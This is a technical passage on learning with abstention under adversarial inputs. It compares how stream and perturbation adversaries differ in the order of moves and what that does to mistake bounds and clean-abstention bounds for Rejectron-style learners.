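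Rejectron meets its guarantee here, since it makes no errors and would have accepted every clean input. But if a rejection counts as a failure, its robust accuracy is zero, whereas h alone would have had 100 per cent. Whether this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. A car that hands control to its driver at every sign with stickers on it is safer than one that misreads those signs, though it still can't read them itself.

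The stream results also assume an order of moves that doesn't fit an attacker who perturbs an input in hand. The stream adversary must decide whether to inject before it sees the clean draw, while the perturbation adversary sees the clean input first. (Goldwasser and colleagues' adversary sees the whole clean test set before changing it, so their guarantees do cover such an attacker.)

The bound of 320 mistakes doesn't depend on this order. Like the mistake bounds of online learning, it holds however the adversary chooses the inputs, as long as the labels are realizable. It would therefore still hold if the attacker looked at all 10,000 clean inputs and perturbed every one.

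Only the proof of the bound on clean abstentions uses the order of moves. It treats each clean input as a fresh random draw, on which the learner abstains with probability at most 2/β. An attacker who sees the draw first can perturb every input the learner would answer and leave alone only those on which it would abstain. The learner then abstains on every remaining clean input, so the 2/β bound fails.

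The expected total is still at most two, although Blanchard and colleagues state this only for an adversary who decides first. Over all 10,000 original draws, including those the attacker later replaces, the learner would abstain on at most two on average. The draws left unchanged are a subset of these, so the learner can't abstain on more of them. This argument isn't available when D is unknown. The √(dT) bound on clean abstentions requires the adversary to fix its injections in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts each perturbation to the clean input.
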